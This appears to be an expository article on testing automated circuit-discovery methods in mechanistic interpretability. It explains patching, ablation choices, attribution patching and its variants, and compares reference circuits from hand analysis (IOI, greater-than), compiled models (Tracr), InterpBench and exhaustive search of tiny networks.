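# Checking circuit-discovery methods against known causal structure in small language models

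## Circuits, interventions and attribution scores

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Researchers found the first circuits in language models through long manual investigations. Automated methods now do much of the searching, and many rely on attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the result of an experiment on the model.

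A common way to test an automated circuit-discovery method is to run it on a small model where earlier analysis has already established a circuit, and check whether the method recovers it. For example, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, took three published circuits as the ground truth and scored their method on how well it recovered them. How much this test proves depends on what the methods compute, which in turn depends on the model's architecture and on the experiments the methods try to approximate more quickly.

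### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes it as the model that circuit researchers study most often. Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and these vectors then pass through twelve layers in sequence.

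Each layer contains 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. Its query and key inputs together determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and its value input determines what the head copies from those tokens. The MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

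What makes this architecture convenient for circuit work is the way the components communicate. None of them overwrites the vector it receives. Each reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

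where $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer k, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each read.)

A head in the tenth layer receives the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP layer in the nine layers before it. An experimenter can change one term of this sum without changing the others. This lets us draw the model as a graph in which each head and MLP layer is a node, with an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the embedding at one end of the graph to the logits at the other.

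### Activation patching

Every experiment of this kind starts from a pair of prompts. Hanna and colleagues give the example of subject–verb agreement. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are". The corrupted input, "The key on the cabinet", differs in one word and shifts the model towards "is". A convenient measure of the behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which should be high on the clean input and low on the corrupted one.

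Activation patching uses the pair to test whether a given component matters. For one attention head it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean input, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one.
3. Let all the later components compute as usual from whatever they now receive.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of an untouched clean run.

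In an invented example, the clean run gives a logit difference of 2 and the patched run gives 0.5. The patch lowers the difference by 1.5, so the head evidently carries some information about whether the subject is plural. If the difference had stayed at 2, the head would be either irrelevant to the choice or replaceable.

The experiment tests only the difference between the two prompts. Both are in English, mention a cabinet, and need a verb next. Components that handle those shared features produce the same output on both runs, so patching them changes nothing, however important they are. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian translation locates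 the parts that store the language of the prompt and may not affect factual recall. A circuit therefore depends on which prompts are contrasted, so two teams that pick different corrupted prompts can find different circuits in the same model and both be right.

One can also patch in the other direction, copying a clean activation into a corrupted run and checking whether the right answer returns. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary, while putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If a node C works only when both A and B do, corrupting A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, but restoring either one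 restores C.

Real models contain the second arrangement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) knocked out the GPT-2 small heads that supply the right name in a sentence about two people. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A method that corrupts one component at a time tends to underrate heads with such backups, even if its measurements are exact.

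All of this applies to edges as well as nodes. Patching a node sends the altered output to every later component, while patching an edge sends it only to the component at the far end of that edge. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes edge patching as more precise and notes that patching a node amounts to patching all the edges that leave it. For example, head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A and merely boosts or damps the signal. Patching whole heads gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them, because that path carries an effect only in the second case.

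### What goes in place of an activation

Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and copying from a paired prompt is one way to do it. The choice of replacement value matters. For example, suppose a head writes a single number into the residual stream, 10 when the subject is plural and 8 when it is singular.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0. It is the simplest option and the hardest to interpret. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset. They also found the results noisy. In the example, 0 is far outside the range of values that the later layers receive from this head, so if the model fails, the cause might be the missing offset rather than the loss of information about plurals.

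Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over some set of prompts. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, that average is 9, which keeps the offset and removes the information about number. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states more generally that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the prompts and preserves information that is constant across them. The set of prompts therefore determines what gets deleted. An average over plural subjects only is 10, the same as the clean value, so the ablation removes nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. The sentences of the task itself all contain a repeated name, and an average over them would have preserved that information.

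Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, which in this case is 8 if that prompt has a singular subject. Patching in the head's output on the paired corrupted prompt is a resample ablation with a hand-picked sample. When the samples are random, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends averaging over many of them. It warns that the outcome still differs from a mean ablation, because a mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of inserting different activations.

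Mean ablation and resampling can give very different results for the same component. Suppose an activation a is 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half, and behaviour is measured by min(a, 1), the smaller of a and 1. On a clean input with a = 2, the measure is 1. Mean ablation replaces a with its mean, 1, so the measure stays at 1 and the component looks useless. Resampling replaces a with 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, so the measure averages 0.5 and the component looks important. Both results are correct, so anyone comparing a new circuit with an old one should find out which ablation produced each.

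### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The same interventions can test a whole circuit at once. A circuit's faithfulness is how well the model keeps its behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean input and give each node the sum of its incoming edges. Edges inside the circuit carry the output from the current run, and edges outside it carry the output from the corrupted run. The result is an ordinary clean run if the circuit contains every edge and an ordinary corrupted run if it contains none. Since Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, the test corrupts nearly all the edges and checks whether the model still correctly predicts "are".

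A faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit but has missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit to contain all the nodes that the model uses for the task. Researchers can test this by knocking the same nodes out of both the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still perform alike. In the example, knocking out all the nodes of the discovered circuit leaves nothing in that circuit to do the task, but the full model can still do it with the other circuit. This difference in performance shows that the discovered circuit is incomplete.

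Strictly, the gap should be small for every possible set of nodes to knock out. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 nodes, which gives about 67 million such sets, so they tested a sample. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that their circuits were complete but could not, for much the same reason.

The third criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit contain no irrelevant nodes. Because of the backups, removing a node from one of the twin circuits barely affects the model's performance, which would seem to make every node in both circuits superfluous. The criterion therefore requires only that, for each node, there is some set of other nodes such that, once that set is removed, removing the node as well substantially harms performance. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that in much of the literature, researchers show only that a circuit is sufficient and don't claim that it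 is minimal.

Hanna and colleagues note that many different circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, while a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be close to unique. If an earlier analysis tested its circuit only for faithfulness, a new method checked against it can return a different circuit without either being wrong. Writers also use these terms loosely. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit often counts as "faithful" only if it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, which is a stronger requirement than still producing the behaviour when everything else is ablated.

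### Estimating a patch from a gradient

To build a circuit automatically, a method needs a score for every edge. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. That total is correct only if each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate destinations, which gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits.

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge. With a thousand prompt pairs, that comes to more than 32 million runs. Nanda introduced a shortcut in *Attribution Patching* (2023) because one run per patch, though tolerable for a small model or a coarse question, quickly becomes impractical for bigger models or fine-grained questions. Syed and colleagues included exhaustive patching as a comparison on one task with a model smaller than GPT-2 small, but left it out on GPT-2 small because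 it took too much compute. Hanna and colleagues later did run it on GPT-2 small, but it was slow. ACDC, an automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, avoids some runs by working backwards from the output and following only those edges whose patch changes the measure by more than a threshold. It still needs a run for every edge it tests.

The shortcut is first-year calculus. If a function has slope g at some point, then moving a small distance d changes its value by roughly d × g. A patch moves an activation from its clean value to its corrupted value, so the distance is known, and the slope is exactly what the standard training software computes when it runs a model backwards. Syed and colleagues applied this to every edge in the graph and named the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from node u to node v, in the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the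 attribution score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s)$$

Here s is the clean input. The vector $z_u$ is the output of node u on the clean input, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one, so the bracket is the change that a patch would make. L is a loss, which is low when the model does well. When performance is measured by logit difference, L is the logit difference times −1. $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of node v on the clean run. Each entry of this vector is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding number in v's input rose. The ⊤ means that we take the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

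All the edges into v share one gradient, because v's input is a sum and a small change to any term has the same effect as the same change to the total. A single backward run gives the gradients for every v, and two forward runs, one clean and one corrupted, give every $z_u$ and $z'_u$. The scores can then be computed by multiplication, so the method needs three runs instead of 32,491.

A positive score means that corrupting the edge would raise the loss, so the edge supports the behaviour, while a negative score means that the edge works against it. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value, and keep the highest-ranked edges as the circuit. They use absolute values to keep edges that hurt performance, because these are also part of how the model does the task, even if a circuit without them would score better.

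### Where the estimate goes wrong

A slope describes a function near one point, but a patch can move an activation far from that point. For example, suppose a single activation a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the measure of behaviour is min(a, 1). This measure rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation.

Patching a from 3 to 0 lowers the measure from 1 to 0, a change of −1, which is the largest effect any activation can have. EAP multiplies the distance, 0 − 3 = −3, by the slope at a = 3, which is 0. The score is therefore 0, and EAP ranks the activation alongside components that have no effect.

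Hanna and colleagues designed a variant to deal with this. It borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for working out which parts of an input influence a prediction, and so has the name EAP-IG. It takes the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted input to the clean one and uses the average:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

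The first bracket is the same as in EAP. The symbols z and z′ without a subscript stand for the embeddings of the whole clean prompt and the whole corrupted prompt. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their embeddings can be subtracted. The number of steps is m, and k counts through them. At step k, the method feeds the model a blend of the two prompts, k/m of the way from corrupted to clean, and takes the gradient there. No text corresponds to a blend of "key" and "keys", but the model can still run on it because it accepts any vectors as input. At the last step, k = m, the blend is the clean input, so EAP-IG with one step is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes about five times as much computation as EAP.

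In the toy case, with a moving in a straight line from 0 to 3 as the blend changes, the five steps give these slopes:

| Step k | Value of a | Slope of min(a, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.2, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. This is much closer to the true value of −1 than 0 was, but still well short of it. Ten steps would give −0.9, and a hundred would give −0.99. Four steps would give −0.75, which is more accurate than the result with five, because the score depends heavily on where the sample points fall relative to the bend.

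Errors of this size can change how activations are ranked. Suppose a second activation has a linear effect with a true value of −0.7. Both methods estimate this effect exactly, but they rank the second activation above the first, even though the first matters more. A circuit limited to one of the two would then include the wrong one.

More steps don't always help, either. EAP-IG interpolates the entire prompt between its clean and corrupted versions, so other activations change along with the one of interest, whereas a patch holds them at their clean values. Suppose the measure is the product a × b, with both activations at 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone changes the measure by −1, which EAP estimates correctly. EAP-IG gives −0.6 with five steps and approaches −0.5 as the steps increase. If the measure is instead min(a + b, 1), each activation backs up the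 other, so patching a alone has no effect, and EAP correctly gives 0. EAP-IG gives −0.4 with five steps, which is wrong as an estimate of the patch's effect but a better hint than the patch that a belongs in the circuit.

The choice of measure can make EAP fail. Some researchers prefer to measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which works for any task and is a standard measure of how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. On the clean run, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero. EAP then gives all 32,491 edges a score of 0. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific measures. EAP-IG can use the divergence because its blended inputs lie away from the minimum.

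Beyond toy functions, Syed and colleagues compared their attribution scores with exact patching in a small model completing the documentation of a Python function. The scores matched poorly, accounting for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The slope of the fitted line suggested that EAP overstated effects about twofold. The worst outliers were edges that start at the embeddings. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from clean to corrupted for these edges, they found curves instead of the straight line that EAP assumes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components.

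Although EAP's estimates are this rough, it still recovered published circuits better overall than ACDC, which actually performs the patching. Syed and colleagues call this surprising. Part of the explanation may be that a ranking can remain useful when its scores are inaccurate, as long as the important edges stay near the top. Success in a recovery check is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Attribution has meanwhile become a standard tool. The survey by Barez and colleagues presents EAP as a core method with a family of later refinements, including EAP-IG, and repeats the caution that a first-order estimate may miss nonlinear effects and interactions. Because an attribution score estimates the effect of an intervention without running it, the score can be too high or too low, so the methods that depend on it need checking.

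### Features and transcoders

Heads and MLP layers are convenient nodes but not very informative ones. "The MLP in layer 6 matters" doesn't explain much, and going down to single neurons is less help than one would hope, because a neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Many recent methods therefore use features as nodes. A feature, in this sense, is one learned direction in a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of a large set:

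$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where x is the activation vector, b is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, which for nearly all features on any given token is zero. Researchers, or increasingly other language models, then look at the passages on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "plural nouns". The label is a guess about the feature, and a separate thing from the feature itself.

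A transcoder uses the same kind of features as an autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing one set of activations, it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Circuit Tracer, which Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and computes how strongly each active feature influences each later one on a single prompt. It needs no corrupted input, so its edge strengths measure something different from EAP scores, although both are called attribution. Barez and colleagues caution that a transcoder only approximates the layers it replaces, so a circuit that runs through its features may cover only part of what the original model does.

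## Choosing a known structure to test against

A recovery check tests whether a method finds a known structure, called the reference circuit. If the reference is wrong, a good method can fail the check, and a bad method with the same error can pass it. The check's reliability therefore depends on how researchers established the reference. Some references come from long manual analysis of a trained model, and others from models that researchers built around a chosen mechanism. In very small networks, a computer can find the reference by trying every possible circuit. Sometimes the reference is just the output of an earlier method.

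### Circuits found by hand

The best-known reference is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

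A simple way to do the task is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small do roughly this. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits. At each stage they patched the direct paths from every head to the components they had already identified, and then looked at where the influential heads attend. In the order in which the model runs, the mechanism goes like this:

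1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads produce the same signal by a more roundabout route, with the help of Previous Token Heads.
2. At the last word of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal into the queries of the next group of heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John".
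3. Name Mover Heads, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Nine heads perform the first step together, four are S-Inhibition Heads, and three are Name Mover Heads. Two Negative Name Mover Heads do the opposite of the Name Mover Heads, lowering the logit of the name they attend to. The remaining eight heads are backups for the Name Mover Heads.

Some of the evidence for these roles doesn't depend on ablation. To test whether the Name Mover Heads copy names, Wang and colleagues used the weights to compute what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

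The evidence for the circuit as a whole is more mixed. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit accounts for 87% of the full model's performance. Each of the 26 heads also passes a minimality test, though some change the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues report that the circuit fails the hardest tests of completeness. When they knocked out heads at random, or removed a whole class at once, the circuit and the full model stayed close. They then ran a greedy search, which picks heads one at a time to make the gap between the two as large as possible. The search found sets of heads that produced a gap of up to 3.09, about as large as the circuit's entire logit difference. Nobody had yet explained what these sets have in common.

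Wang and colleagues also tried a naive circuit with about half as many heads as their 26-head circuit, leaving out the backups and the Negative Name Mover Heads. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit's differs by 0.46, so selecting on faithfulness alone would favour the naive circuit. Random knockouts reveal incompleteness much more easily in the naive circuit, which is the reason to prefer the larger one, but both do about equally badly under the greedy search. A discovery method could therefore return the naive circuit and be penalised for all the missing heads, even though that circuit reproduces the behaviour better than the reference does.

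The reference also has a large gap because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers when they searched for the circuit. In a side experiment, they found that the model still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but couldn't do it when they knocked out all the layers after the first together. The MLP layers are therefore involved somehow, so a method that returns some of them as nodes hasn't necessarily made an error. Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads.

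There is a problem of format too. Each node in the IOI circuit is a head at a particular token position, while the edges that EAP scores in GPT-2 small don't distinguish positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* adds that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes, so the 87% is not a test of the edges. Anyone who wants an edge-by-edge comparison has to convert the circuit first. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, use a version with 963 edges. On prompts they had held out, it gives the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, so whatever is missing seldom changes the answer on prompts of this kind. (Sentences built differently are another matter.)

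*Case Study*, an online review of the evidence for the IOI circuit, also reports that no one has systematically tested whether knocking out the circuit damages unrelated tasks. If it does, some of the 26 heads may process names or grammar for many tasks, including IOI.

The evidence that the heads inside the circuit belong there is much stronger than the evidence that the heads outside it don't. A method has almost certainly gone wrong if it misses all three Name Mover Heads, but one that adds a head to the circuit's 26 may have found something that Wang and colleagues overlooked.

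The other widely used circuit in GPT-2 small compares numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid ending. They measured performance as the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, which averages 81.7% for the full model. In the corrupted inputs, they replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, so nearly any ending becomes valid.

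Tracing paths back from the logits led to seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. The MLP layers then raise the probability of later years. The first of the four does this mostly by influencing the other three. The last one raises the probability of about the 50 years after the start year, which would make sense for the length of a war.

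When only the circuit's paths carry the real sentence and everything else carries the corrupted one, the measure is 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When the two are swapped, it drops to −36.6%, which means the model gives the wrong years more probability than the right ones. The circuit is therefore largely sufficient and necessary on these prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 small also uses this circuit when it makes a related mistake, predicting a later year when a sentence states when something ended and the model has to fill in when it started.

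It is less clear how the MLP layers make the comparison. The start years form an orderly arc in the vectors that enter these layers, but the arc may not explain the comparison, because ablating the dimensions that contain it barely affected performance. In one of the MLP layers, the ten most important neurons together compute a rough version of greater-than, but no single neuron computes it. The reference therefore provides solid evidence about which layers matter but weak evidence about what happens inside them. The main version of the circuit begins at the attention heads, and an appendix traces it back to the input tokens, so a recovery check needs to state which version it uses.

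Two smaller circuits, Docstring and Acronym, often accompany these. Docstring completes the documentation of Python functions, and Acronym predicts the letters of an acronym. In the versions Geng and colleagues use, the greater-than circuit has 235 edges and Docstring has 24, while Acronym consists of eight whole heads. A method can do very well on one circuit and badly on another just because they differ in size. Geng and colleagues use the published circuits as starting points for comparison. They evaluate these references alongside the alternatives and don't assume that a reference must always perform better, which seems the right way to treat anything found by hand.

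### Mechanisms built into the model

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is no ground truth for a circuit such as IOI, because the circuit isn't completely faithful and so may not be the one the model uses. Choosing the mechanism first and then making a model that has it avoids this problem.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) obtains a known structure with a compiler, which translates human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The code is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. These operations either change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, or select some positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

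For example, one of their programs computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages these marks over all positions up to and including the current one.

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out every value each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately into an attention or MLP block from a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges the blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to every other variable's. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

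The circuit in the compiled model for the "x" program is known without running an experiment. The model's residual stream has only 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. One MLP layer computes the mark, and one attention head computes the fraction by averaging. The architecture requires one more attention layer and one more MLP layer, but both do nothing.

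The models that offer this certainty are less realistic than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. Tracr models also lack layer normalisation and superposition, the tendency of trained networks to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. These differences make the test easier than it should be. In the "x" model, the idle layers output nothing on either the clean or the corrupted input, so EAP multiplies the gradient by a difference of exactly zero. In a trained model, irrelevant components have small, noisy scores, and much of the difficulty is telling these from the scores of minor but real components.

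Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model went from 14 dimensions to six with no loss of performance. A model that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy when compressed, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original. Their average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The compressed model had apparently switched to a different way of encoding where each token should go. When this happens, the original program no longer describes the model exactly, so it can't serve as a reference for how the model works, even if their answers still match.

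InterpBench deals with this by training its transformers on interventions as well as answers. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues start with the desired circuit and assign each of its nodes to a component of an untrained transformer. During training, they repeatedly replace a node's value in the desired circuit with its value on another input, do the same to the corresponding component of the transformer, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. They also penalise wrong answers that the transformer gives without any intervention.

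The training described so far is an existing technique called interchange intervention training, and it has a loophole. Suppose the desired circuit has one node, which computes 3x + 2. A transformer could learn to compute 3x + 2 in the assigned component while one spare component adds x to the output and another subtracts it. The two cancel, so the output is correct both in normal runs and when the assigned component's value is replaced. But patching either spare component alone changes the output, so a discovery method would be correct to report that component as important, and the check would count the report as an error.

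Gupta and colleagues close the loophole with a strictness loss. They also patch the components that have no counterpart in the desired circuit, and penalise the transformer if its output changes. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of intervention gave the right output every time on separate validation data. The evidence for these models' structure therefore comes from tests, whereas a Tracr model's structure follows from how the compiler wrote the weights.

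The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's do. Gupta and colleagues compared histograms of the weights for one task. They also ran ACDC on the InterpBench, Tracr and ordinary models, and ablated the parts it left out of the circuit. The effect on accuracy in the InterpBench models tracked the effect in ordinary models more closely than the effect in the Tracr models did.

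Still, the match is only partial, because components outside the circuit affect the output under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true". A likely reason is that the strictness loss allows these components to contribute a constant, which only zero ablation removes.

A more serious problem for attribution is that Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, perhaps because they trained the models to perfection. They suggest this could explain why plain EAP did poorly on the benchmark. They also call InterpBench a worst-case test, because a method that fails on it will not give faithful results in the largest language models either. That inference seems hasty for gradient-based methods, which might fail on InterpBench because its training procedure made the gradients small. Ordinary training needn't shrink them as much.

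The granularity of the reference also matters. In the InterpBench version of IOI, each node of the desired circuit corresponds to an entire layer, so the reference can't show which head in a layer is responsible. Geng and colleagues had a related problem when they converted InterpBench's node-based references into sets of edges, because copying the listed edges can leave out contributions that the original nodes make. They instead kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. They accepted a conversion only if it reproduced the original outputs under resampling, mean and zero ablation, since an unchecked conversion can make a correct reference wrong. Their ten largest suitable references have between 72 and 587 edges.

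### Networks small enough to search completely

When we build a mechanism into a network, we know one circuit that works, but not how many others would also work. In a tiny network, a computer can count them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a small MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and called a circuit perfect if it got every validation example right.

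They found 85 perfect circuits in this one network. They also found about 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

Many of the 45,543 readings arise from freedom in choosing the threshold above which a neuron counts as "on". Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It computes OR if the threshold is 0.2 and AND if the threshold is 0.6. Both readings are consistent with the activations, and each neuron that allows two readings can double the number of readings for the circuit. A recovery check usually compares only which components and edges belong to a circuit, so the count of 85 circuits is more relevant.

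The count of 85 needs some care because the criterion requires only correct answers, so a perfect circuit with one superfluous edge can count as another perfect circuit. The criterion also involves deletion, which amounts to zero ablation, and it doesn't test for completeness. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore be able to perform the task without being what the network normally uses. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the sparsest circuit, but they report that neither sparsity nor simplicity identified a single explanation in their experiments.

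The median number of explanations (perfect circuits with a consistent reading) rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models perform many tasks at once, which gives some reason to hope that they have fewer explanations for each task, but nobody can check this by enumeration.

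The obstacle is the number of candidate circuits. The XOR network has 18 edges, which gives 262,144 ways to keep or drop them. With five neurons per hidden layer, it would have 40 edges and about a trillion ways. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of ways has nearly 10,000 digits. Méloux and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a network that is larger than the XOR network and tells handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone.

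They acknowledge that toy MLPs differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why it would. The naive IOI circuit gives their argument slight support, because it differs considerably from the 26-head circuit in the same real language model, yet both pass a faithfulness test.

An exhaustive search provides a complete list of the circuits that meet a given criterion, which can serve as a reference. A method fails by that criterion if it returns a circuit that isn't on the list. Any of the 85 circuits on the list counts as a working circuit, so choosing one of them as the correct answer to score methods against would be largely arbitrary.

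### What an earlier method found on one prompt

The weakest kind of reference is the output of an earlier automated analysis of a single prompt. An example is a causal thread that someone has traced in GPT-2 small on one sentence. A causal thread is a chain of features with the same meaning in successive layers, each causally sustaining the next. Such references are attractive because they take little effort to produce and can be as fine-grained as the new method requires, whereas for most behaviours nobody has analysed circuits by hand at the level of individual features.

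A single prompt isn't enough to distinguish the features a behaviour needs from those that are active only because of the sentence's content. If the sentence is about keys on a cabinet, a feature for household objects may turn up in the chain even though it has nothing to do with choosing "are" over "is". Wang and colleagues could average out such incidental features over thousands of sentences.

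The other problem is that the old method and the new one can make the same error. If both rely on gradients, both will give a saturated activation a score near zero and wrongly treat it as unimportant. Even the IOI circuit isn't entirely free of this problem. *Case Study* notes that Wang and colleagues used patching and ablation both to find the circuit and to test it, though they also had evidence from the weights and attention patterns. A single-prompt reference may have no such additional evidence, in which case the check measures only whether two methods agree. Interventions on the original model, repeated on other prompts, can improve such a reference considerably. Until someone has done them, it's better to call the reference a hypothesis than a known structure.

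### Certainty against realism

We can be most sure of the structure in compiled models, followed by InterpBench models. Exhaustive search is as exact as compilation about what works, but I rank it third because it usually fails to single out one circuit. Hand-found circuits with published tests come fourth, and single-prompt structures last. Ranking by realism would almost reverse this order. Lindner and colleagues themselves advise treating results on compiled models as a minimum bar, since a method can pass there and still fail on a model that learned its own mechanism. It is therefore sensible to test a new attribution method on one reference with a built-in mechanism, to catch plain errors, and on at least one hand-found circuit in a trained language model.

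| Type of reference | Source of the knowledge | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program (Tracr) | The compiler wrote the weights from the program | Low: mostly zero weights, no superposition, no layer normalisation | A method passes because the model is too clean |
| Model trained to follow a graph (InterpBench) | Training on interventions, then tests on validation data | Medium: natural-looking weights, but very small models with one task each | Small gradients penalise attribution methods; constant contributions from outside the circuit |
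| Exhaustively searched network | A computer tried every circuit, or every sufficiently sparse one | Very low: a few neurons computing logic gates | Many circuits pass, so no single one is the answer |
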